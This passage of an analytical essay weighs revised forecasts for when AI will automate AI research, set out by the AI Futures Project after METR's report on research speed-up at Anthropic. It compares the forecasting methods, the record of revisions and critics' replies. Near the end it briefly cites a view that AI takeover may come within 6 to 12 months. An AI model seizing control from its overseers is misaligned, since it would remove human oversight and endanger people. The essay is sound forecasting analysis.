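months. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. In a March poll of 130 research staff, Anthropic had found a median self-reported gain of about 4 times. Starting from 4 cuts the wait to 13 months. Starting from October's informal poll, which averaged 12, cuts it to four. Kokotajlo had discounted the self-reports heavily, and whether that was right makes a difference of well over a year.

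The method based on uplift per ECI point gives two dates for a SAR because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year earlier. If the employees' reports are accurate, AI was already helping then, so its contribution has risen less steeply since and the forecast is December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation then, the whole speed-up has happened since, and the steeper rise gives a forecast of July 2027.

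The AI Futures Model simulates thousands of futures, and the filtered model keeps those that match METR's estimate. The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up research further. When the team also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's help grows more slowly after May in futures that match both figures than in most futures that match only the November figure.

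### How much of the evidence is shared

The six methods share inputs, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The research-taste and filtered-model dates, and the argument that each ECI point now adds more help, all depend on the speed-up that METR measured. The research-taste method is also a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the team used the filtered runs to judge which of its settings were plausible. The mid-2028 date comes from employees' reports, which are also an input to the December 2027 date. The automation levels come from Claude's ratings of work at Anthropic. Nearly all the new evidence therefore concerns one company, and something unusual about that company could shift several dates together.

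In August, the team's forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder. The team called this agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but less than three months later it concluded that its model had badly underestimated how fast AI's help was growing.

Anthropic's redactions affect some dates far more than others. According to 凤凰网, the forecasters note that a public curve supports the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark growth, while much less public evidence supports the 80% and 1.7 figures. The research-taste method depends only on the faster pace, whatever caused it, but the filtered model depends on AI being the cause, so the February date relies on evidence that readers cannot examine.

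The research-taste method has a different weakness. Anthropic's index covers tasks that software can grade, but research taste involves choices that nobody can grade when they are made, such as whether to abandon a failed experiment or try it again. If taste improves more slowly than index scores, the July and September dates are both too early.

### A pace the model had almost ruled out

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, and the other authors' versions gave a lower chance.

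A surprise that large can mean that the August model was wrong or that METR's measurement is. The model gave a 4% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more. If METR's findings were ten times as likely at a true multiplier in that range as at a lower one, the chance would rise to 29%. To raise it above 50%, they would have to be more than 24 times as likely. The evidence is probably not that strong, because METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3. This calculation assumes that the August model deserved full trust, but Kokotajlo had already suspected that its dates were too late.

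Filtering avoids this question by treating 1.7 as a fact. Fewer than 40 of every 1,000 futures in Kokotajlo's August forecast would pass the filter, and those have unusual settings. In a typical remaining future, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations designed by public models were useful, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. The February date is best read as a consequence of assuming 1.7, and the overall forecast of some time in 2027 is less extreme.

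Lifland and colleagues considered new parameter values and changes to the model's structure as explanations for the miss. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is close to full automation. This would fit the model's history, since *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the forecast later largely because the team had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

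They also warned that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The warning deserves to be taken seriously because critics found faults in the original AI 2027 code, one of which moved a median by nine months. An error of that size could easily move a date in late 2027 into 2028, though it would not make the overall forecast absurd.

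### The record since April 2025

The authors' dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier in every update of 2026.

| Forecast | Stage | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
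| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The rows need to be compared with care because they don't all date the same stage. When the scenario appeared, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The April 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in November 2027 and a SAR about a year later. By November 2026, the forecast date for a SAR had moved to roughly the date previously given for the automated coder.

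Lifland's change is the most striking. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder alone was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. Lifland now expects a SAR by the end of 2027, and the authors name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the revision.

The team's comparisons of reality with AI 2027 moved in the same direction. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which implied a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. It raised the figure to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. But Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Uplift was the scenario's weakest prediction early in the year,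 yet by November the team judged reality to be ahead of the scenario because of AI's effect on the pace of research. Some of that reversal must come from real improvement in AI, but the team had also switched from its own estimates to METR's.

### Replies to the revision

The most detailed objection is in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* by Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments than its past growth would imply. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly get more done. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but did not publicly rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

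In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24 times. If experiment compute doubled in this way and AI caused the rest of a doubling of the pace, AI's multiplier would be 2 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.6, which would barely change the forecast. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help, but each would then have to contribute a factor of about 1.4. If every doubling has the same effect, experiment compute would have to be about three times its trend level. METR may already have allowed for such growth in its 80%, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to settle this.

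Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli's figures imply that a team must grow fourfold to match a doubling of everyone's speed. Losing 40% of the staff is then equivalent to a speed-up of

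√(1 / 0.6) = 1.3

By the same rule, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its AI. Tadepalli suspects that few people at the company would agree. Asking about trade-offs is probably better than asking for a multiple, because it makes people consider what they would lose. But OpenAI's question used GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, as the baseline, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help that model gave. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher, though not by much.

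Tadepalli also argues that METR studied AI's effect on AI research, so its results are little help in predicting how soon AI will outperform experts in other fields. Progress there may depend on data that no AI company has. This argument weakens the forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, but does not affect its SAR dates. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up even though its reported automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's, so AI's help may not yet determine which company leads. Public models are only partial evidence of who leads, since each company also has unreleased ones.

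Anthropic's explanation of its early progress is a further reason for caution. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as crediting the identifiable gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing those involved. METR's account is consistent with this, since it gives AI most of the credit only for the later acceleration. But the 1.9-fold slope covers the whole year. One public reanalysis found it possible that part of the rise was a single jump at Mythos and that the underlying slope is only 1.63 times the old one. In that case, crediting AI with 80% of the increase in slope gives it a multiplier of about 1.5.

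In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of these revisions should have come months ago, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace. Others moved further, according to the same post, with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seeing a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expecting superintelligence by 2030.

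Mowshowitz's odds fit the public evidence better than those in the AI Futures forecast. Even without the redacted material, the rise in Anthropic's scores makes 2027 a serious possibility, but putting the odds well above 50% requires trusting METR's judgement about the cause of the rise or assuming that research taste keeps pace with benchmark scores. Anthropic's next few models should help distinguish between the methods. In the scenarios that produce the February date, automation keeps adding speed, so the company's index should soon rise noticeably faster than 29 points a year. A continued rise of 29 points a year would rule out February, though the July and September dates would remain possible.
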